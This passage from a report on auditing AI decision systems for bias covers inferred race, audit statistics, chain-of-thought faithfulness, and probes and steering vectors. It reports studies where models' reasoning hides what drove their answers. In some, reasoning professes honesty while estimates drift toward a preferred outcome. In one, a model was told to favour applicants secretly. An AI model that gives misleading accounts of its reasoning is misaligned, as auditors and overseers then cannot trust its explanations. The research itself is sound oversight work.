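They also show that an audit can find nothing because it uses the wrong formula for standard errors. To check whether insurers' use of claims costs acted as a proxy for race, they modelled the prices with and without each area's racial make-up and measured how much the weight on claims costs changed. The standard formula treats the two models as if they came from unrelated data, although both describe the same prices. It flagged none of the 34 insurers. The correct formula gave standard errors 92% smaller on average and found a significant change for all 34, and the change exceeded 10% for 16 of them.

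### When nobody recorded the group

These calculations all assume the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages. Job applicants can decline to answer, and most of those in the pymetrics data did. If 60% don't answer, an audit that needs 4,350 people in each group has to start with about 10,900 in each.

Auditors often infer race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method combines census figures on surnames and places:

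P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood whose share of the country's Black population is four times its share of the white population. The odds that this person is Black are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A common extension of this method also uses first names.

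*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared this extension's results with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It gave each voter the most likely label. About 74% of the voters it labelled Black had reported being Black, but the method missed 35% of Black voters and labelled most of those white.

Such errors tend to hide a gap because each labelled group contains members of the other. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give a formula for two groups in one area, assuming that names are related to the outcome only through race:

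estimated gap = true gap × (1 − a − b).

Here a is the share of people labelled Black who are not Black, and b is the share of people labelled not Black who are Black. Xin and colleagues' statewide counts for North Carolina give a = 0.26 and b = 0.10. A true gap of 3 points would therefore appear as 1.9 points, and detecting it would take about 10,800 people with each label instead of 4,350.

But the errors can also inflate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Mixing the groups alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap between the inferred groups was $3.42. A likely reason is that both the premiums and the inferred labels depended on where people lived. The method is more likely to label Black voters correctly if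 they live in mostly Black areas, so if premiums are higher there, the people it labels Black will have unusually high premiums. For Asian voters, inference reduced the gap from $2.04 to $1.77.

### Bounding the gap

An auditor can use the probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to one group, but the estimated gap then depends on how the auditor uses them. Suppose half of all taxpayers have an 80% probability of being Black and half have a 20% probability, and the tax authority audits 1.0% of the first half and 0.4% of the second. If audit rates depend only on which half a person is in, the average rate is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88% for Black taxpayers and 0.52% for others, a gap of 0.36 points. If the rates depend only on race, they must be 1.2% for Black taxpayers and 0.2% for others to match the same totals, a gap of 1 point. If being Black and being in the first half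 both raise the rate, the true gap is between 0.36 points and 1 point.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, applied this reasoning to about 148 million US tax returns. The lower estimate weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black, and the upper estimate is the slope of a regression of audits on that probability. The true gap lies between them if Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same inferred probability, and if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher inferred probability are audited more often. The researchers found support for both conditions in 2.5 million returns that they matched to North Carolina voter records.

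Researchers estimated that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The range is wide because the Internal Revenue Service doesn't record race, but even its lower end is a large disparity.

Both estimates also need accurate probabilities. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) compared inferred race with recorded race in tax data. It found that the inference method overstated the chance that non-white people were white, and so understated racial gaps in a tax credit for low earners. Elzayn and colleagues reduced this risk by recalibrating their probabilities against the voter records.

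An auditor who wants a single figure has to make a stronger assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surnames are related to the outcome only through race, after accounting for location and other recorded facts. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) makes a similar assumption. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, weighting by standard probabilities gave a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the Black–white impact ratio, while their method gave 2.2. Part of the improvement came from adjusting the probabilities for income.

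An auditor can also estimate bias without inferring anyone's race or sex. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census records occupation and ethnicity. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) generate combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, and calculate the impact ratio for each. In 25,000 simulations, the resulting range always contained the true ratio, but its average width was 1.8, too wide to distinguish severe bias from none. The method can still give a clear result in some cases, such as US census income data, where every possible impact ratio for women was below 0.8.

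## Does a model's stated reasoning reveal its biases?

An auditor who has too few decisions for a statistical test, or no record of applicants' race, could instead read the model's stated reasoning. Many language models write step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning behind a rejection counts the applicant's sex against her, the auditor has found a problem in a single decision. This kind of audit is cheap because it needs no paired applications or demographic records, and another AI model can do the reading.

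A model's stated reasoning is another of its outputs, not a record of the computation behind its decision. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything in the prompt can affect each choice. When the model comes to an applicant's work history, the name at the top of the résumé may make "limited experience" slightly more likely than "solid experience". The rejection then follows from reasoning that never mentions the name. The name can also affect the final yes or no directly. Either way, the auditor reads a plausible argument about experience, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

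### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models with questions designed to elicit stereotypes. Each question describes two people who differ in one attribute, such as age or religion, and asks something that the description doesn't settle. The models' explanations often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026). *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the same set of 2,592 questions.

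In most later studies, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

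Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged an illicitly obtained answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

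These percentages depend heavily on the method, so an auditor can't treat a published rate as a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 responses in a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Which text an auditor reads also affects what they find. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. An auditor who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

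Planted hints are unusually easy for a model to mention because the prompt states them outright. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested less obvious cues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics or other preferences. Some prompts summarized the preference, while others included only emails, chat messages or browsing history from which the model could infer it. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one the model uses to look something up.

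When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to follow it. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the preference was only implied or when it came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make these statements more common. A hiring agent that retrieves a résumé works under similar conditions, since the résumé comes through a tool and the name only implies the applicant's race.

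### Reasoning that denies the influence

Newer models often ignore planted hints, so hint tests reveal less about them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the effects of preferences the models already had. In one test, they asked for estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that committed them to donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts reversed the rule.

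The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. If a model does so 90% of the time, the share of biased answers is

(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The share was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6.

The Gemini and Qwen models' reasoning often openly included the aim of triggering the good donation, while the Claude models' reasoning usually contained assurances of honesty. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Before reaching 36 million, its reasoning described 48 million as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed".

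No single estimate can be proven biased, so Betley and colleagues calculated the minimum number of false denials. Suppose 80 of 100 estimates must be biased, and only 30 of the estimates on the good side came without a denial. Even if all 30 are biased, at least 50 biased estimates came with a denial. By this cautious count, a large share of the Claude models' biased estimates came with a denial.

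The same pattern appeared in a more realistic setting, though it was less pronounced. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user named another company. In their reasoning, the models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged any effect on the estimate.

These results aren't a reliable ranking of the companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude, and a model may score well only because it lacks the preference being tested. For closed models, they mostly read summaries of the reasoning, which are all the companies normally release. For the donation test, they also obtained Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, which mentioned the influence even less often than the summaries did.

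### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't list everything that affected a decision, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. To test this, they had three small models answer each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would both follow the hint and mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. With two other kinds of hint, increasing k made little difference.

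The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if a model mentions a hint in only one response out of eight, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or 88%. Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is stronger. They found that reasoning can be part of how a model reaches its decision even when it doesn't mention the hint, because it can still carry part of the hint's effect to the answer. Similarly, a name might lead a model to describe someone's experience more harshly, and that description could then affect its decision.

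Whether an explanation is false or only incomplete matters for judging whether a model is deceptive, but much less for an audit. An auditor who reads one such explanation misses the bias either way. Sampling several responses to the same application would help auditors find some biases, with little extra work.

### Combining paired tests with the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) look for unverbalized biases, which are attributes that shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning seldom cites. They examine the decisions first and use the reasoning only as a second check.

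For an application x, let x⁺ be a version that adds or strengthens an attribute and x⁻ a version that removes or weakens it. D⁺ is the set of applications that the model accepts only as x⁺, and D⁻ is the set it accepts only as x⁻. Together they are the flipped cases. The attribute is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
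2. The reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of flipped cases:

(1/|D⁺ ∪ D⁻|) × Σ V(x) ≤ 0.3.

The sum covers all the flipped cases. V(x) is 1 if the reasoning for either version gives the attribute as a justification, and 0 otherwise. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as giving it as a justification.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole search, which needs only black-box access. To test loan decisions, they began with 2,500 invented applications. A program sorted these into ten clusters of similar texts and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 model read the 30 examples and proposed attributes that might sway a biased person, without seeing any decisions by the model under test. It also wrote instructions for adding each attribute to an application and for removing it.

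A second model used these instructions to write the paired versions, and a third judged whether the versions in each pair differed in any other way that might matter. The researchers discarded an attribute if more than a quarter of its sampled pairs failed this check. After they also removed duplicates, 152 of the 256 proposed loan attributes remained.

The model under test then made decisions on a sample of the original applications. The researchers dropped any attribute that its reasoning cited in more than 30% of them, since that attribute wasn't hidden. They tested the remaining attributes on about 200 pairs, then roughly doubled the number of pairs at each stage. At every stage, they dropped any attribute that the reasoning cited in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

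The researchers used the Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms across so many attributes. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of false alarms, because a chance gap has several opportunities to look significant, so they required stronger evidence at earlier checks. If the final test requires a z-score of z, a test after a fraction t of the data requires z/√t. With 84 attributes, the threshold is 3.43 at the end and 6.87 after a quarter of the data. The researchers also stopped testing an attribute once its chance of ever reaching significance fell below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for seven models and three tasks.

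Claude Sonnet 4 routinely cited 68 of the 152 loan attributes in its reasoning and cited another 59 when decisions flipped. Of the remaining 25, 22 had no significant effect and three were unverbalized biases.

### What the search found

The models decided which applicants to interview for jobs, approve for loans and admit to university. The seven models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B).

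| Attribute | Task | Models with an unverbalized bias | Size in percentage points | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | Women |
| Sex | Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | Women |
| Sex | Admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | Women |
| Race or ethnicity | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 | Black candidates |
| Race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 | Minorities |
| Race or ethnicity | Admissions | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 | Minorities |
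| Religion | Loans | 1 of 7 | 3.7 | Minority religions |
| Spanish fluency | Hiring | 1 of 7 | 4.0 | Spanish speakers |
| English proficiency | Loans | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 | Applicants with error-free English |
| Formal writing | Loans | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 | Formal writers |

The paper counts 52 biases, but many are different tests of the same bias, such as changing a first name and changing a pronoun. Grouping them as in the table leaves 31.

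The religion result shows how little a single explanation can reveal about bias. The researchers changed one sentence about an applicant's religious affiliation and left the finances alone. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 92 more approvals. The reported p-value, about one in a million, implies that the decision changed for roughly 350 applications, with about 220 changes favoring the minority religion and 130 favoring the other. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

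In its reasoning for the rejection in one flipped pair, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In its reasoning for the approval, it treated the same ratio as a concern that good credit outweighed. Either explanation would look reasonable to an auditor who saw it alone.

The last three rows of the table list attributes that earlier audits of these tasks had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for an IT job whose description didn't mention languages. In a small follow-up on four other models, Spanish generally had a larger effect than French or German, which suggests that the models may be responding to ethnicity as well as language skills. On loans, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded request for $73,937 to fund a vacation, and its reasoning called the purpose a "significant red flag". It approved the same request when it was worded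 formally. An applicant who received the explanation for the rejection would not learn that the writing had mattered, whether or not a lender may consider it.

The reasoning revealed some large effects, but not the much smaller effects of sex and race. In one hiring test, living near the job raised a candidate's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, and the reasoning cited location in every case where the decision changed. In another, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time.

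Good results on hint tests may not carry over to biases like these. An earlier study found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints 59% of the time and ordinary models 7%. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built from the same base model, they found three unverbalized loan biases in each. This is only one pair of models on one task, but it gives auditors little reason to assume that a reasoning model will disclose more.

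### How reliable are these findings?

The effects are small. Half are below about 3.1 points, and the largest is 6. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading the sizes as lower bounds because their strict threshold screens out borderline results. The threshold misses small biases, so there are probably more than they found. But the measured sizes of the biases that pass tend to be too large, since a small bias is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its measurement.

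Only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all 52 passed significance tests. GPT-4.1's preference for women on loans, for example, was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. The mismatch is at least partly because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals wider than necessary. The other 17 biases aren't necessarily false alarms, but an auditor should confirm them on new applications before acting on them. When the researchers ran the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a bias favoring women every time but one favoring minority ethnicity only twice.

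An AI judge decides what counts as citing an attribute. In a sample of 100 cases, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time. When it disagreed, it had usually marked a citation where they hadn't, and this kind of error can hide real biases. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain applicants and conceal the reason. Their search caught 34 of 40 such biases and missed the other six because the judge mistook related words for a citation.

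The definition has a similar gap, because reasoning that dismisses an attribute as irrelevant still counts as citing it. The search can therefore discard a bias that the model's reasoning denies. Grok's loan reasoning sometimes described an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". In admissions, Grok's reasoning mentioned so many personal attributes that the first filter removed 69 of 79, and the search found no unverbalized biases. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the underlying biases still exist, so a model may still be biased when this method finds nothing.

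Some of the pairs are also implausible. The religion example gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, and another application came from a janitor earning $156,564 a year. A model may react to these oddities rather than to the attribute being tested. The quality check removes many bad pairs, but it can also rule out whole subjects. One test of age failed because the pairs that made a candidate look older also gave them more experience.

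### What a reader can conclude

Even complete reasoning is useful only if the reader can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in software. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but agreed with human graders on only 42% of one model's analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched the graders on 53%. Spotting a bias may be easier or harder than spotting an error in a security analysis, so an auditor who uses an AI reader has to test it on cases with known answers.

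Bias can also show in the reasoning when the decision hasn't changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added demographic descriptions to medical cases and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. In other cases, the explanation changed but the answer didn't. Some changes may be legitimate, because age or sex can matter to a diagnosis. A difference in the wording of explanations is a reason to run a paired test on the decisions.

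Simpler models, such as those that set insurance prices, don't write out their reasoning, but companies often explain them with charts of how each input affects the result. Huang and Hooker warn that these charts can look neutral even when the model's decisions aren't. They advise companies to compare the model's outputs for different groups of real customers.

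## Can bias be measured inside the model?

A model's stated reasoning can omit a factor that influenced its decision, but that factor still has to act through the model's activations, which an auditor with white-box access can read and alter. Most researchers who do this use small open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Suppose a screening model represents each application at some layer as two numbers, called activations. Real models use thousands for each word. The activations average (5, 2) for women's applications and (1, 4) for men's. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. Here it could subtract the second number from the first and predict "woman" if the result is positive. The probe would be right about nearly every application if each one's activations are close to its group's average.

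A steering vector is a direction in the activations that stands for a concept. For gender, the auditor can use the difference between the two averages, (4, −2). Adding it to a typical man's activations, (1, 4), gives (5, 2), the same as a typical woman's.

A probe can read gender at this layer, so the model encodes it there. Whether the model uses gender depends on the later layers. Suppose they calculate the applicant's score as the first number plus twice the second. The typical woman then scores 5 + 4 = 9 and the typical man 1 + 8 = 9, and adding the steering vector changes the score by 4 − 4 = 0. If the later layers simply add the two numbers, the woman scores 7 and the man 5. The probe gives the same answer in both cases, but gender affects the decision only in the second.

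A model can have harmless reasons to encode gender, such as choosing between "he" and "she" when it summarizes an application. A probe that detects gender inside the model is therefore weak evidence of bias.

### What a probe can miss

Mo Hai and Haifeng Li show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that it is easy to misjudge even whether a model encodes an attribute. They tested six open models for gender, race, religion and age, writing 340 pairs of sentences for each attribute that differed only in a marker, such as "man" or "woman". They scored the probes by AUC, here the chance that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. The AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

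The researchers then built sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a marker, and randomly labelled the rest, which mentioned no group. The AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models were the same.

Hai and Li derive a formula, the purity law, that predicts this fall. Let m be the share of texts with a marker, and let s be the separation, the distance between the two groups' average activations in units of the spread within each group. The best possible AUC is

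m² × Φ(s/√2) + 2m(1 − m) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − m)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms cover the three things that can happen when the auditor draws one text from each group. With s = 8 and m = 0.3, both texts have a marker 9% of the time, and the probe almost never ranks them wrongly. Exactly one has a marker 42% of the time. The probe is then right in 99.8% of cases, because unmarked texts fall about halfway between the groups. Neither has a marker 49% of the time, and the probe can only guess. The total is

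0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754.

If only 5% of the texts have a marker, the best possible AUC is 0.55, close to chance. A more powerful classifier wouldn't help, because the formula assumes that unmarked texts contain no information about their labels.

A perfect AUC also gives little information about the size of the separation. When every text has a marker, any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997. GPT-2 XL's separation was about 40 for age and Qwen2.5-7B's was about 8 for gender, yet both had an AUC of 1.000.

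An auditor can calculate in advance how many marked texts a probe needs. When the separation is small, the minimum share is approximately

m* = 2.05 × (z_α + z_β) / (s√n),

where n is the number of texts in the test. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.64 and z_β is 0.84. With s = 1 and 300 texts, at least 29% of the texts need a marker. With 1,200 texts, the minimum is about 15%. Halving it takes four times as many texts because it falls with the square root of n.

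Once the separation between the groups exceeds about 6, increasing it further does not lower the minimum share of texts that must be marked. With 300 texts, about 5.5% must be marked for even a 50% chance of detection. These figures are for the best possible probe. On artificial data, detection with trained probes took two to two and a half times as many marked texts.

With fewer marked texts than the minimum, a probe is likely to score near chance whether or not the model encodes the attribute. Hai and Li therefore tell auditors to report such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". An auditor can count the marked texts before starting and collect more if there are too few.

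Probes can produce false alarms too. Researchers often split one dataset in several ways, test a probe on each split and average the results. When Hai and Li did this with pure noise and treated five splits as five independent experiments, they got false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate fell below 5% when they didn't count the splits as extra evidence and increased the ordinary standard error by 40%.

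Text without a gender marker can still carry a stereotype. Hai and Li took probes trained only on sentences with gender markers and applied them to sentences that named an occupation but no gender. The probes tended to put male-dominated occupations on the male side and female-dominated ones on the female side, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.87. This shows that the models associate occupations with gender, but not whether they would treat a male nurse's application differently from a female nurse's.

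A simple probe can also miss a sensitive attribute that someone has tried to remove. *FairSplit* (2026) divides a model's internal representation into a part that should be free of the attribute and a part that contains it. On features from CLIP, a model that links images and text, a linear probe was only 50% to 64% accurate on the part that should be free of the attribute, but a small neural network recovered the attribute in every setting. Hai and Li found that such networks usually did worse than linear probes on unedited activations with 300 texts, so they seem most useful after an attempt at removal.

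### Encoding race without using it

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a paper by two Bank of England researchers, found that Google's Gemma 3 12B encoded race but barely used it in mortgage decisions. The researchers gave the model 1,500 pairs of invented applications, one with a typically white name and the other with a typically Black name. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. With so few differing decisions, 1,500 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 percentage points in approval rates, so the test would probably have detected a larger gap.

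The average difference in activations between the two sets of names grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 (in the model's own units) in the next-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. In the layers the researchers checked, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations.

Tripathy and Buckmann then used this difference as a steering vector on 32 approved applications with white names. When they added 40 times the natural difference in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became rejections. Rejections rarely became approvals, whichever way they steered. As a check, they repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But these differences were also much smaller, so the check doesn't separate the effect of race from the effect of a larger steering vector.

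The steering experiment moved the activations 40 times as far as the average difference between the groups, which is farther than changing a name normally moves them. The paired test had already measured the effect of changing a name, and it was close to zero. The steering experiment shows that information about race could affect this model's decisions, which might matter if someone retrained it, but it doesn't show that this information affects the decisions now.

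A model's activations can contradict its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. The models encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, but some or most of them answered "male" when they had to choose a gender. An auditor who relied on a probe of the activations would have predicted those answers incorrectly.

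Weaker encoding of race doesn't guarantee less bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that training a model to be less aware of race can increase its implicit bias, because the model becomes less able to recognize bias.

An auditor can test whether a model uses an attribute by deleting the attribute's direction from the activations and seeing whether decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and sex. A change is evidence that the model was using something along that direction. The absence of a change is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that deleting one direction doesn't erase the information, so the model may still have access to the attribute, and the auditor should train a new probe on the edited activations to check.

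### Steering as an audit

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turn steering into a full audit procedure. To find a vector for gender, they start with sentences containing gender stereotypes, which ChatGPT wrote for an earlier dataset. They use the model's output probabilities to measure how strongly it associates each sentence with women or men. They then subtract the average activation for neutral sentences from each sentence's activation and average the results, giving more weight to sentences with stronger associations. They use a second set of sentences to choose the layer and the vector's length.

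The next step is to neutralize the applications. The researchers remove any explicit mention of sex, but the activations may still lean one way because of an occupation or another proxy. Let h be the activations for an application, h₀ the average for neutral sentences, v the steering vector, and u the same vector scaled to length 1. The edited activations are

h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·u]u + λv.

Subtracting the application's existing lean moves the application to a neutral point, as in Karvonen and Marks's edit. The last term adds a new lean, from fully masculine at λ = −1 to fully feminine at λ = 1. The vector's length is set so that this range matches the strength of the model's associations on ordinary sentences.

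The researchers run the model at 11 values of λ, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the model's sensitivity to gender. For example, if the average probability of a "bad credit" rating is 45% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope is −5 percentage points. The model passes if the slope is within a tolerance the auditor has chosen. A slope of 5 points means a 10-point difference between λ = −1 and λ = 1, so the slope isn't on quite the same scale as the gap in a paired test.

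Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks and compared it with ordinary paired tests. They used three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three specialized for law, finance and medicine.

In the admissions task, a model decided whether to accept a student based on grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name. In the medical task, it answered exam questions about patients whose sex or ethnicity varied. Both methods found gaps of less than one point for most models. These small gaps are reassuring because a method that disturbs a model's activations might find bias everywhere.

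The results were different for credit and criminal convictions. The credit task used 1,000 profiles of German loan applicants. Changing the stated sex changed Llama 3.1 8B's probability of predicting bad credit by 0.7 points, whereas steering gave a slope of 5.1 points. Men received the worse ratings in both tests.

In the conviction task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, written either in African American English or in the English most common among white Americans. Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often. Steering towards the "Black" end of the race vector gave a slope of 19.7 points.

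### When the tests disagree

Cyberey and colleagues also ran the conviction task with the defendant's race stated outright, as in "a Black man". They built a second race vector from texts that people wrote as members of their own racial group or of another. The table shows differences in percentage points, and a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Paired test, dialect | Paired test, race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
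|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, but steering towards "Black" made them all convict more often. Post-training may explain part of this, if it teaches models to be careful when a prompt mentions race but not when a dialect only implies it. Cyberey and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflict between the two paired tests, which is that the models often associated a sentence with a group other than the one on its label.

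The researchers consider steering more reliable because both vectors produced an effect in the same direction for every model. This shows that the direction of the effect is repeatable, but two vectors can share a flaw. The dialect vector comes partly from tweets, so it may capture informality as well as race, and the extra convictions could reflect a bias against casual speech. The second vector makes this explanation less likely, but it also reduces the estimate for Saul-7B from 19.7 to 4.6 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. Even if they are right, an auditor couldn't report 19.7 points as a precise measurement.

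Which test measures the real risk depends on what the model will receive. If case files state the defendant's race, the test that states race is the closest match, and the risk is that the model favours Black defendants. If the model receives only transcripts, the dialect test is closer, and its largest gap is 2.9 points. Steering estimates how decisions would change if the internal signal for race were stronger or weaker than the text makes it, which matches neither situation.

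A high slope is still a reason to look for real inputs that produce the bias, such as transcripts with more pronounced dialect. Until someone finds such inputs, the slope measures the model's sensitivity, not how it treats defendants.

### Does steering find real bias?

Cyberey and colleagues ran such a search for the credit task. They removed the applicant's stated sex and added first names. They used US birth records to determine what share of people with each name were female. If the sensitivity to gender found through steering was real, names more strongly associated with one gender should produce larger gaps.

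They did for Llama 3.1, where the gap was 0.5 points when the researchers left out only the most ambiguous names, those with 40% to 60% female bearers. It rose to 1.3 points when they left out names between 10% and 90%, and to 4.3 points when they kept only names that belong almost exclusively to one sex. In the next table, a negative number means women received fewer predictions of bad credit than men.

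| Model | Paired test, sex stated | Paired test, most gendered names | Steering, main vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

The finance model, Fin-Llama3, is the most persuasive case. Stating the applicant's sex suggested a small bias against women, but both steering the model and signaling gender through names suggested a bias against men. The match between those two results isn't conclusive, because names can suggest more than gender.

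The researchers also checked whether steering affected anything besides gender. For each item in an applicant's profile, they calculated how much of the variation in the model's predictions it explained by itself. In Llama 3.1, credit history explained 33% of the variation when the profile had no name or sex, 34% with steering and 37% with names. Across the four models, steering changed the figures for the five most important items by at most one percentage point, while adding names changed them by up to seven. Steering therefore left the models' use of the financial facts almost unchanged, although the vector could still contain something that isn't in the profile, such as a style of writing.

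The researchers did not run a similar check with names for convictions, where the tests disagreed most. All the models were small, so the results may not apply to the much larger ones companies deploy. The vectors also reduce gender to a line from masculine to feminine and race to a line from white to Black, which the researchers call a gross oversimplification. A bias that affects only Black women might not show on either line. A model can also be sensitive to a concept that never appears strongly enough in its actual inputs to change a decision.

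### Measuring perceived competence

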